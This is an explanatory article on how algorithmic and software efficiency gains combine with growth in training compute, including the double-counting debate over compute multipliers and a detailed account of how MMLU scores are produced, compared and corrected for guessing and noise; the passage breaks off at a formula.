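# Algorithmic progress in AI: how it multiplies with computing power, and what MMLU and other benchmarks can show of it

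## The two drivers and the terms used to measure them

Artificial intelligence has improved because developers use more computing power to train their systems, and because better algorithms, data and training methods get more out of each unit of that power. Researchers measure the first driver by counting arithmetic operations. The second has no unit of its own, so they measure it by how much computing power it saves. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) count one method as twice as good as another if it reaches the same result on a test with half the computing power. Later authors usually compare their own estimates with the ones in that paper.

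### Training and what it costs

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible continuation. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues turned about 16 billion words of web text into 23 billion tokens, using a vocabulary of about 50,000 distinct tokens. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A large model has billions of them.

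During pre-training, the first stage, the training software feeds the model text, checks the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. These adjustments reduce the loss, which for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. The loss is 2.3 if that probability was one in ten, 1.6 if it was one in five, and zero if the model was certain of the token. Researchers average the loss over text they kept out of training, and lower is better.

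According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), pre-training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but little polish. Post-training then refines this model through further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

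Training compute is the number of operations that all this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, each one an addition or a multiplication). For pre-training there is a handy approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train the model on one token. In the forward pass, each parameter multiplies one number and the result is added to a sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter contributed to the error, takes about twice as many, so it adds four more. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, calculates that training the model's 174.6 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The calculation leaves out attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, which typically took less than 10% of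 the total in models of that time.

A model's size alone is a poor guide to its training compute. *UberWeb* (2026) applies the formula to Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and gets 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than five times the figure for GPT-3, although Qwen3-8B is less than a twentieth as large. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for any one token, and only those active parameters count in the formula. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. Companies often don't disclose the formula's two inputs, so many of the compute figures in this field are outsiders' estimates.

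### One curve, and what a better method does to it

Suppose a developer trains a series of models by the same method, each with more compute than the last, and plots loss against compute. The points fall close to a smooth curve, and a scaling law is a formula for it. A common form is

L = L∞ + a / C^α

where L is the loss, C the compute, L∞ a floor below which the loss cannot go, and a and α constants that researchers fit to the data. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a version without the floor and found an exponent α of about 0.05 for compute that the developer divides well between model size and data. So small an exponent means that improvement is steady and expensive. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, and halving it would take 2²⁰ times the compute, about a million.

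Such a curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes. If the curve has a floor, the loss above the floor forms the straight line. People are tempted to extend the line, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, warns that the law is a local empirical model and that different ranges can have different slopes. Kaplan and colleagues, whose fits covered many orders of magnitude, also expected their line to flatten eventually.

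A better method reaches any given loss with less compute, so the whole curve of loss against compute moves to the left. The size of that shift is the compute-efficiency gain. If the old method needed 10²³ FLOP to reach some loss and the new one needs 2.5 × 10²², the gain is 4×.

The same shift also means that a developer who still uses 10²³ FLOP now gets a result that would have taken 4 × 10²³ FLOP with the old method. The larger figure is the run's "effective compute". With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, this fourfold increase lowers the loss by about 7%. A fourfold saving sounds much larger than a 7% lower loss, but both describe the same improvement, so it helps to check which one a headline uses.

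Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call the first reading the access effect and the second the performance effect, terms from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of capability. The performance effect raises the level each developer can reach, including the richest, who therefore tend to stay ahead. To illustrate falling costs, they report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper chips account for part of that drop, which is a reason to measure software progress in FLOP rather than dollars.

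A single number can describe the shift only if the old and new curves are parallel. If the new curve is steeper, the gain grows with compute, so researchers learn little about the gain on large models by measuring it on small ones.

### What counts as software

Software progress is any improvement in algorithms, data or training methods that lowers the training compute needed for a given capability. Strictly, algorithmic progress is the part that comes from architectures, optimisers (the rules for adjusting parameters) and training methods. But people often use the term for all software progress, including better data quality, as the research organisation Epoch AI notes on *AI software progress*, a page that collects its work on the subject. In a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 paper, called the name "probably a bit of a misnomer" because better data may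 account for most of the gains.

Some of the changes concern architecture, the way the network's parts connect. Earlier language models were often LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. The transformer, which replaced them, lets each token draw directly on the others around it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports small training runs with both. Ho's newsletter gives the gain from a modern transformer over an LSTM as 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the gain grew with compute.

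Another kind of gain needs no new network at all, only a better division of the same compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues' fits favoured size: with ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about five times larger and use only about twice the text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) came out for far more text. One of its fits pairs a model of 175 billion parameters with 4.3 trillion tokens, and another with 12 trillion, where GPT-3 had made do with 0.3 trillion. DeepMind's models Gopher and Chinchilla show the two recipes side by side, in figures from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022):

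| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.46 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.63 × 10²³ FLOP |

The compute is nearly equal but divided very differently. Ho and colleagues calculate that the newer recipe cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of their time.

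To improve the quality of GPT-3's training data, OpenAI trained a simple classifier to tell curated documents from raw web pages, used it to favour the pages most like the curated ones, and removed near-duplicates. Favouring those pages lowered the loss on a range of other texts.

Post-training can make a modest base model much more capable. In one form, the model attempts mathematics or programming problems whose answers a program can check, and it is rewarded for correct attempts. Bengio and colleagues cite GPT-5 as an example of greater efficiency because it does better than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, on a range of tests, even though OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's focus on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

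Two further kinds of progress fit the picture of the shifting curve badly. One is engineering that uses chips better. FlashAttention, which Ho and colleagues list among the innovations of the period, computes the same attention result while moving less data in and out of a chip's memory. This saves time and money but leaves the FLOP count about the same, because the count does not depend on hardware or on the speed of the implementation. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026) gives this independence as its reason for using FLOP counts. Strictly speaking, FlashAttention therefore brings no compute-efficiency gain, though it lets a developer afford more FLOP.

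The other awkward kind of improvement comes from methods used while the model is answering. Bengio and colleagues mention that models became sharply better at adding large numbers, without retraining, once users prompted them to work step by step. Such methods use more inference compute, the computing power that a finished model uses to answer, so anyone who counts only training compute will see a better score with no increase in compute. Ho and colleagues left this kind of improvement out of their estimate, along with post-training.

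### Catching up and moving the frontier

"The yearly rate of progress" can mean two things. Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the rise in the best capability that any model has reached. The fall in the cost of the ImageNet classifier from $1,000 to $5 is an example of catch-up progress, because its 93% accuracy was no longer new by the time the cost reached $5.

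Distillation can speed up catch-up without advancing the frontier, whereas an improvement that simply moved the curve to the left would do both, since it would reduce the compute needed for old results and make new ones possible with the compute the old ones used to take. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability with little compute. Ho's newsletter cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of Google's language model BERT with 3% of its compute budget. This appears as a gain of more than thirtyfold because the usual accounting includes the compute used to train the student but not the teacher. Distillation also depends on having a teacher already. If the largest model in existence took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, distillation can reproduce much of its ability with less, but it does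 not let anyone use another 10²⁵ FLOP to train a better model. An estimate that includes distilled models can therefore show very fast catch-up and be a bad guide to progress at the frontier.

Both ideas require a way to tell whether two models are equally capable. Loss works for models that share a vocabulary and a test text, and Ho and colleagues used it with long-established text collections. But loss is hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently, and it is a poor guide to what a model can do for a user. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, an objective measure such as loss, from capabilities such as solving coding problems, which may appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Researchers need a common test to hold capability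 fixed while they compare how much compute different models took to reach it.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, cites published estimates of how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls, ranging from 3× to 60× a year. The low figure is Ho and colleagues' estimate for pre-training up to 2023. The high figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers 2023 to 2025, includes post-training and measures catch-up progress. The error bars in the estimates Ho collected for his newsletter are wider, from about 1.1× to 300×. Over three years, a rate of 3× would cut the compute for a given capability to 1/27, and a rate of 60× would cut it to less than 1/200,000.

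## How efficiency gains multiply with growth in computing power

Software progress lowers the compute needed for a given result, while developers have more compute each year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4× to 6×. The two gains multiply, so a developer with five times the compute who also gets three times as much out of each unit has fifteen times the effective compute.

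### Effective compute

Let C be training compute and S the compute-efficiency gain over a chosen older method. Effective compute is the product of the two:

E = C × S

If C grows by a factor g in a year and S by a factor h, then E becomes gC × hS, which is gh times what it was. So yearly growth factors multiply. Logarithms turn the product into a sum,

log E = log C + log S

and growth measured in logarithms therefore adds. Doublings show this most simply. Compute that grows 5× a year doubles about 2.3 times in that year, and software that improves 3× a year doubles about 1.6 times. Together that makes 3.9 doublings, or 15×. After two years the factor is 15 × 15 = 225, of which compute contributes 25 and software 9.

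Because the logarithms add, it makes sense to ask what share of the growth comes from software. With these rates the answer is log 3 / log 15, or 41%. The 3× is Ho and colleagues' estimate for pre-training, and other values give quite different pictures. Here compute grows 5× a year throughout:

| Software progress per year | Growth in effective compute, one year | Growth over two years | Software's share of logarithmic growth |
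|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 8× | 64× | 23% |
| 3× | 15× | 225× | 41% |
| 10× | 50× | 2,500× | 59% |

All of these rates are plausible. The lowest is close to an early measurement in image recognition, and 10× is Anson Ho's best guess in his newsletter for Epoch AI, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. After two years, the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 39. Uncertainty about compute growth matters much less. If compute grew 4× or 6× a year instead of 5×, it would grow 16× or 36× over two years instead of 25×.

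Software's 41% is a share of effective compute, not of points gained on a test. Effective compute has no upper limit, but a score stops at 100%, so the relation between them can't stay linear. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test, and would score 75% with ten times the effective compute and 90% with a hundred times. If compute and software each improve tenfold, each supplies half of the logarithmic growth in effective compute. Compute seems to add 35 points and software 15 if the developer scales up compute first, but the numbers swap if the better software comes first. The two together produce the 50-point gain, and there is no arithmetical reason to prefer either way of dividing it. If the model had started at 98%, the same hundredfold growth could have added at most 2 points.

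Multiplying C by S also assumes that a gain is the same at every scale. If the gain grows with scale, as the transformer's gain over the LSTM did, a developer can raise S by raising C, and the split into 41% and 59% no longer has a clear meaning. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues made that comparison in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They also found that S can't be calculated by multiplying the gains from separate improvements. The gains from the changes they tested one at a time multiply to 21.7×, but the same changes combined gave 7.9×.

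### An early estimate from image recognition

The idea of combining the two trends in this way dates back to at least 2020. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used open-source code to train AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012, and a series of later networks. They recorded how much compute each network needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, which was 79.1%, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses. They calculated compute by multiplying the number of operations per image by the number of images in the dataset and the number of passes through it.

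EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet because it used 22 times fewer passes and half the operations per pass. Hernandez and Brown estimate that efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew 1.68× a year. Over the seven years between the two models, Moore's law, the trend in the number of transistors on a chip, would have made computing about 11 times more efficient.

The 44× figure is approximate. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its makers had stopped there, the calculation would have given 30×. Lowering the later networks' learning rate more smoothly often raised their measured efficiency two- to fourfold but hardly changed their final accuracy. The gain also depends on the task. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a gain of 61× in three years.

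"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" combines the gain in efficiency with the growth in compute. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000×. Efficiency improved 25× over the same period, before EfficientNet, so effective compute grew 7.5 million times. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency gains supplied about a fifth of that growth. Effective compute here means the compute needed to scale up the models of 2012, with more parameters, more data and some tuning but no new algorithmic ideas, until they matched the models of 2018. Nobody ran that experiment, and the paper describes this part as more speculative than the rest.

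They believed 25× was probably too low, because the measurement starts with AlexNet and so leaves out whatever computing power AlexNet saved over earlier methods. For new capabilities, they thought the uncounted saving might be 100× or more. Their reasoning seems right, but they had no way to measure that saving. The 1.68× rate is for image classifiers in the 2010s, so it offers little guidance on language models in the 2020s.

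### Where the growth in compute comes from

Pilz and colleagues describe training as two conversions. A developer first turns money into operations, at a rate that depends on the chips, and then turns operations into performance, at a rate that depends on the algorithms. Growth in compute is therefore growth in spending times growth in operations per dollar.

According to the Epoch AI dashboard, training costs have been rising 3.5× a year, and since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year. Multiplying the two gives compute growth of 5.2× a year, close to the 5× that Epoch AI finds for compute directly. The match is partly luck, since the chip figure covers only the years from 2023 and Epoch AI measures chip performance in bit-operations instead of FLOP. With an older estimate that chip performance per dollar grows 1.35× a year, the product is 4.7×,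 still close to 5×. If software improves 3× a year, higher spending supplies roughly 45% of the logarithmic growth in effective compute, software 40% and cheaper computing 15%.

Chips have become cheaper per operation even though each chip costs more. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 did at its launch in 2016, adjusted for inflation, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Epoch AI calculates that this is 37 times more performance per dollar. Progress has been uneven, with performance per dollar barely changing in the period leading up to mid-2024 and then about doubling as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

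Spending has grown much faster than that. In figures collected by Pilz and colleagues, training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the computing for a frontier training run cost about $500 million, and they expected $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 1,600 times as much as GPT-3.

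Part of the extra money pays for longer runs. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020. A run that lasts twice as long on the same chips uses twice as much chip time, so the 3.5× already includes this growth, and multiplying by it again would count it twice. Dividing it out leaves about 2.5× a year for more chips and more expensive ones. Epoch AI attributes about a third of all scaling since 2018 to longer runs, although 1.4× out of 5× is only a fifth on the logarithmic scale used above.

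Training runs can't keep getting longer at this rate. A developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms, so a very long run risks being out of date before it ends. Epoch AI puts the longest sensible run at about nine months and expects frontier developers to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. After that, developers would need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same pace.

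### Counting the same gain twice

Some engineering work is hard to classify as either compute or software. Chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data from one another, so they never reach the speed on their specification sheet. Programmers can raise their utilisation, which is the fraction of that speed they do reach. They can also adapt a training method to lower precision, storing numbers in fewer bits so that the chip performs more operations per second. Like FlashAttention, both kinds of work give a developer more FLOP for the same money, so estimates of compute growth based on FLOP already include their effect.

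In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a widely cited guess that the yearly gain is now about 4×. He calls an improvement that halves the cost of a given result a 2× "compute multiplier". He counts changes to the model's architecture and ways of running it more efficiently on the hardware as compute multipliers, and says new generations of hardware have the same effect. He starts from a 2020 paper by his team that found 1.68× a year, which matches Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling. He says the older figure left out efficiency and hardware, and that progress has probably sped up since.

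Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suspects that much of the 4× is double counting. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he imagines Anthropic training a model at 60% utilisation and then buying more chips. The bigger cluster has new communication problems, so utilisation drops to 40% until clever programming brings it back to 60%, a 1.5× improvement. If the cluster doubled in size, the available FLOP also doubled, because utilisation is the same as before. That doubling already includes the programmers' work, so counting their 1.5× again as a software gain would give a total of 3× instead of 2×.

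His other example is a new chip that supports lower precision. Anthropic's staff get training to work with the coarser numbers without much loss of quality, and the price falls by a factor of 1.3. To outsiders, this looks like a chip that does more operations per dollar, so they count it as hardware progress. If Anthropic also counts it as algorithmic progress, multiplying the two kinds of progress includes the 1.3 twice, for a gain of 1.69×.

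The size of the number made Byrnes suspicious. Amodei has worked on transformer language models for at least seven years, and 4× a year for seven years is about 16,000×. Byrnes allows for a slower start but thinks Amodei must still mean at least 3,000×, which he finds absurd for algorithms alone. Better utilisation and lower precision can't account for the rest, because utilisation can't pass 100% and a number can't have fewer than one bit. Byrnes argues that if such work seems to deliver gains year after year, a good part of it must be programmers recovering efficiency they lost with each change of hardware.

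The seven-year calculation is the weakest part of this argument. Amodei gave 4× as the rate "today" and applied it to the cost decreases of 2023 and 2024. A rate that climbed steadily from 1.68× in 2020 to 4× in 2025 would compound to only about 120× over those five years. Byrnes considered this milder reading but thought it too charitable. He also admits that he has no experience training language models and remains confused about what Amodei counts, which could include better data and methods for handling longer texts.

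Even so, Amodei's wording gives some support to the complaint about double counting. His examples are in dollars, and later in the essay he treats the 4× as the yearly fall in the cost of training to a given level. If that fall includes cheaper chips, the correct multiplier is growth in spending, which gives 3.5 × 4, or 14× a year. Multiplying by growth in FLOP counts the cheaper chips twice and gives 5 × 4, or 20× a year. After two years, the totals are 196× and 400×.

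C can be measured in either FLOP or dollars, as long as the unit is used consistently. If C is in FLOP, S should include only what reduces the number of operations needed. Hernandez and Brown therefore left gains from lower precision and better use of the chips out of their 44× figure. If C is in dollars, gains from chips and algorithms can be combined into a single factor, which Pilz and colleagues call "compute efficiency". The choice of unit can greatly change the result. Hernandez and Brown found that the FLOP needed to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, another image classifier, fell tenfold over four years. Entrants in DawnBench, a contest for fast and cheap training, cut the cost of reaching that accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184.

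Counting only operations misses gains that users would notice. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026, Jason Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year while its raw compute capacity grew 2.6×. Counting only operations would have missed the difference, a factor of nearly 1.8, though these figures concern inference, not training.

### Cheaper models and bigger budgets

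Pilz and colleagues' access and performance effects follow from the product E = C × S. Suppose a leader has 10²⁶ FLOP, a follower has 10²⁴, and both use the same software, which improves 3× a year. In a little over four years, the software improves about 100×, and the follower reaches the level where the leader started. The leader has gained by the same factor, so it still has 100 times the follower's effective compute. If the leader also expands its compute 5× a year while the follower's stays constant, the lead grows to more than 80,000× over the same period.

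In practice the two rarely have the same software. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but gave almost no such details for GPT-4 in 2023. A follower may therefore have a smaller S as well as a smaller C. But followers don't always need to train a model. They can pay to use a leader's model, or download one whose developer has released the parameters.

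Followers catch up with richer developers when there is a ceiling on useful performance. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a richer developer has little left to gain. Meanwhile, efficiency gains continue to reduce the computing power followers need to reach the same performance (the access effect).

Efficiency lowers spending if developers want the same result for less money, but not if they want a better result for the same money. With software improving 3× a year and chips 1.49×, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $22 million in a year. Frontier developers haven't taken this saving, since their training costs have been rising 3.5× a year. Amodei attributes this to the value of more capable systems, which he says is so high that companies put every efficiency gain into training smarter models, limited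 only by how much money they have.

Amodei was writing just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had reported training a strong model, DeepSeek-V3, for about $6 million. Nvidia's share price had fallen about 17% after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and Amodei found the fall baffling. He estimated that the normal trend would make a model three to four times cheaper after about a year, and that V3 was also about a factor of two behind the American models on the scaling curve. Multiplying the two factors gives an expected training cost roughly eight times lower than that of the American models. He predicted that American and Chinese companies would adopt DeepSeek's methods and go on spending billions.

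Amodei had a stake in the argument, since his essay argues for keeping American controls on chip exports to China, and those controls matter less if efficiency makes chips unnecessary. But independent data also show prices falling while spending rises. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) found that the price of running a model at a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had been possible only with more expensive models. This doesn't prove that efficiency causes the higher spending, because competition and hopes of revenue would push budgets up anyway.

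"Every gain" is probably also too strong, because developers sometimes use a gain to save money on one model, even while their largest training budgets keep growing. Amodei himself says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which beat the original GPT-4 on almost all benchmarks, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, well below the $100 million reported for GPT-4. GPT-5 was probably another such case.

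## How an MMLU score is produced and how precise it is

Researchers have often used MMLU scores to judge whether two language models are equally capable. An error of a few points in a score causes an error in the estimated compute-efficiency gain, so the sources of error in the score matter.

### The exam

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues wanted a test that would stay hard for longer than its predecessors (*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, 2020). The best models had overtaken people on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, in about a year, and much the same had happened with its harder successor, SuperGLUE. Pre-training data included a great deal of specialised text, but existing tests covered very little of it. So students collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions from free online sources, including practice material for American graduate admissions and medical licensing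 exams. The 57 subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law.

Every question has four options, so blind guessing scores about 25%. One high-school mathematics question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer is 76, but someone who subtracts 25 from 100 and forgets to count both ends would choose 75. Other questions require knowledge more than calculation, such as one on the embryological origin of the hyoid bone.

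Hendrycks and colleagues set aside five questions per subject as worked examples and 1,540 in total for adjusting settings. The rest, at least 100 per subject, form the test. Their paper reports 14,079 test questions, but *The Order Effect* (2025), where models were run on the whole set, reports 14,042.

Crowdworkers without special training scored 34.5%. The figure for human experts, 89.8%, is an estimate, and no group of experts took the test. Hendrycks and colleagues looked up how well candidates at the 95th percentile do on the real exams behind the questions (about 87% for medical licensing) and made an educated guess where they had no such number, so the estimate is unlikely to be accurate to a tenth of a percentage point. A model that scores 90% therefore matches the estimated score of a hypothetical panel of top candidates, each answering only in their own field.

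### From a model's output to a percentage

The testing program first builds a prompt containing a line introducing multiple-choice questions on the subject, five example questions with their answers, and then the test question with its options and the word "Answer:". Researchers call this five-shot testing. The examples show the model what kind of answer to give and improve its score. GPT-3 scored 37.7% without them and 43.9% with them.

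In the original method, the program then compares only the model's probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. The size of the lead doesn't affect the score. GPT-3 was 97.5% confident that human body cells contain 23 chromosomes (they contain 23 pairs), and it lost no more marks than it would have for a near tie. A model can also give the right letter steadily more probability without scoring higher until that letter overtakes the others. This may partly explain why the three smaller versions of GPT-3, with up to 13 billion parameters, all scored about 25% while the largest scored 43.9%.

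Another method lets the model write its answer and checks whether it wrote the right letter. Testers often have to use this method because many companies don't reveal their models' probabilities. It is also stricter. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives the example of a model whose most probable next token is the word "Zygote". The original method can still award the point if the right letter is more probable than the other three, but the written-answer method marks the model wrong.

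Finally, the program averages the results, either over all questions or over the 57 subject scores. Professional law is only one subject, but its 1,534 questions make up 11% of the test. A model that improves by ten points in law and nowhere else gains 1.1 points if every question counts equally and 0.2 if every subject does. Law, moral scenarios and "miscellaneous" together contain 23% of the questions, so these three subjects strongly affect an average over questions.

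### The same model with different scores

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's public leaderboard noticed that LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, scored far lower there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face ran the same models through three programs: the original MMLU program, Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which graded the answers the models wrote, and the Evaluation Harness from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, which the leaderboard used.

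| Model | Original program | HELM | Harness, early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The Harness compared the probabilities of complete answers, each consisting of the letter and the text after it. This probability depends partly on how predictable the wording is, and it tends to be lower for longer answers because they contain more tokens. A model may give the right letter the highest probability and still be marked wrong because another option has more predictable wording. LLaMA-65B scored 15 points lower this way and fell behind Falcon-40B, while GPT-NeoX-20B, which was close to guessing under the other two programs, scored seven points higher. Volunteers later changed the Harness to match the original program.

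Scores for the same model can differ even when everyone means to run the standard test. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, tested 25 models with prompts as uniform as they could make them and compared the results with the developers' own figures. The largest gap was 5.0 points, for Claude 2.1. GPT-4 scored 82.4%, against the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported.

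All eight closed models, which users could reach only through a company's service, scored lower in the retest than their developers had claimed, by 3.1 points on average. Of the 17 open models, which anyone could download, 13 scored slightly higher than claimed. Companies may have chosen prompts that suited their models, but the retest also had problems. Mai and Liang had to reformat the prompts for Claude 2 and tell Claude 3 to reply with a single letter, because it tended to answer in full sentences. They also note that OpenAI had used an internal snapshot of GPT-4 that outsiders could not obtain. Whatever the cause, comparing company figures for closed models with independent figures for open ones favors the closed models by about three points.

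In the best-known case, the 2023 launch of Gemini Ultra, Google reported a score of 90.04%, just above the estimate for human experts. It compared this with GPT-4's ordinary five-shot score, which OpenAI had reported as 86.4%. Gemini Ultra's own five-shot score was lower, at 83.7%.

Google reached the higher figure by having the model write 32 chains of reasoning for each question. If enough of them ended in the same letter, that letter counted as the answer. Otherwise Google fell back on the answer the model gave when it chose the most probable output. Google tuned the required level of agreement for each model on the validation questions. According to *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report, Gemini Ultra scored 84.0% using the most probable output alone, 85.0% with a majority vote on every question, and 90.0% with the fallback rule. GPT-4 rose from 84.2% to 87.3% with the fallback rule,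 and a majority vote on every question gave the same score.

Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 under the elaborate procedure but trailed it under the plain one. The elaborate procedure raised Gemini Ultra's score by six points through extra inference compute and a rule for combining answers, so a comparison of training runs should exclude those points.

### Sampling error and other noise

With the procedure fixed, some uncertainty remains because the test contains only a sample of the questions that someone could have asked. If a model would answer a share p of all such questions correctly, and the test has n of them, the standard error of its score is

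√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 90% on 14,042 questions, the standard error is 0.25 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.5 points. For a score of 50%, the interval is ±0.8. These intervals are small compared with the effects of procedure. Claude 2.1's five-point gap is ten times the ±0.5-point margin at 90%, and adding more questions would not close it. Scores for single subjects are much less precise. With 100 questions, the interval is about ±6 points at 90% and ±10 at 50%.

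The formula treats every answer as independent, which is wrong if a model answers each question several times with some randomness. If the model gave the same answer to each question all ten times, there would be ten times as many answers but no new information, and a naive calculation would make the standard error look 3.2 times smaller than it is. *evalci* (2026), a paper about a software library for such statistics, cites 2024 work by Miller in which the correct standard errors could be more than three times the naive ones.

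Training also adds noise. A developer who trains the same model twice, with different random starting values or the data in a different order, gets two somewhat different scores. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports repeated training runs that differed only in these ways. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the sampling error was ±3.4 points, and the variation between runs was roughly twice as large. The benchmark wasn't MMLU, and the runs adjusted an existing model through a small set of added parameters, so the ratio may not hold for large pre-training runs.

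Few developers can afford to repeat a large training run just to measure its noise. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring instead how much the score varies among the last few saved copies of a model from a single run. Across benchmarks, this closely tracked the variation from different starting values and different data orders. Such checks matter most when someone credits a new method with a gain of a point or two after comparing one run with it and one without.

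### Correcting for guessing

Since a model that knows nothing scores about 25%, the informative part of the scale runs from 25% to 100%. A simple correction stretches that part over the whole range:

corrected score = (score − 25) / 75

Corrected for guessing, GPT-3's 43.9% becomes 25%, and the 86.4% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 becomes 82%. GPT-4's score is about twice GPT-3's before the correction and more than three times as high after it. Hugging Face's second leaderboard seems to have applied the same correction to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam with ten options. In a forum post titled *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, a user reported getting 18.61 for a model that the leaderboard listed at 9.57. With a chance level of 10%, (18.61 − 10) / 90 gives the listed value.

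The correction assumes that a model can either answer a question or must guess at random among all four options. But a model may rule out two options and guess between the others, so the corrected score isn't exactly the share of questions it can answer without guessing. A model's score can also depend on where the correct answer is placed. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) found this effect in every model it tested on MMLU, though the positions that raised scores varied from model to model.

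In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the test with the answer choices in their original order and in two shuffled orders. Their measure counts a question only if the model gets it right both in the original order and after shuffling. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B scored 75.3% on this measure, down from 80.3% on the original test, and Falcon 40B scored 39.8%, down from 54.7%.

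Lucky guesses explain much of these drops. A blind guesser has a one-in-four chance of being right once and a one-in-sixteen chance of being right both times. If the guessing correction holds, Llama reliably answers 73.7% of the questions and guesses on the other 26.3%, so it should get 73.7 + 26.3/16, or 75.4%, right both times. Gupta and colleagues found almost exactly that. The same calculation gives 43.4% for Falcon, which leaves 3.6 points of its drop unexplained.

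Some of the remainder is probably a real effect of option order, since *When Benchmarks are Targets* found that shuffling the options also lowered ordinary accuracy in every model it tested. Gupta and colleagues point out that more than 95% of the original questions list their options in a logical order, such as rising numbers, and that their measure fell most in problem-solving subjects such as high-school mathematics.

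### Why points near the top are worth more

Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a model's errors, while going from 90% to 95% removes half of them. The two steps are equal in points, but the second is usually much harder. A common remedy is to convert a score p, written as a fraction, into its logit:

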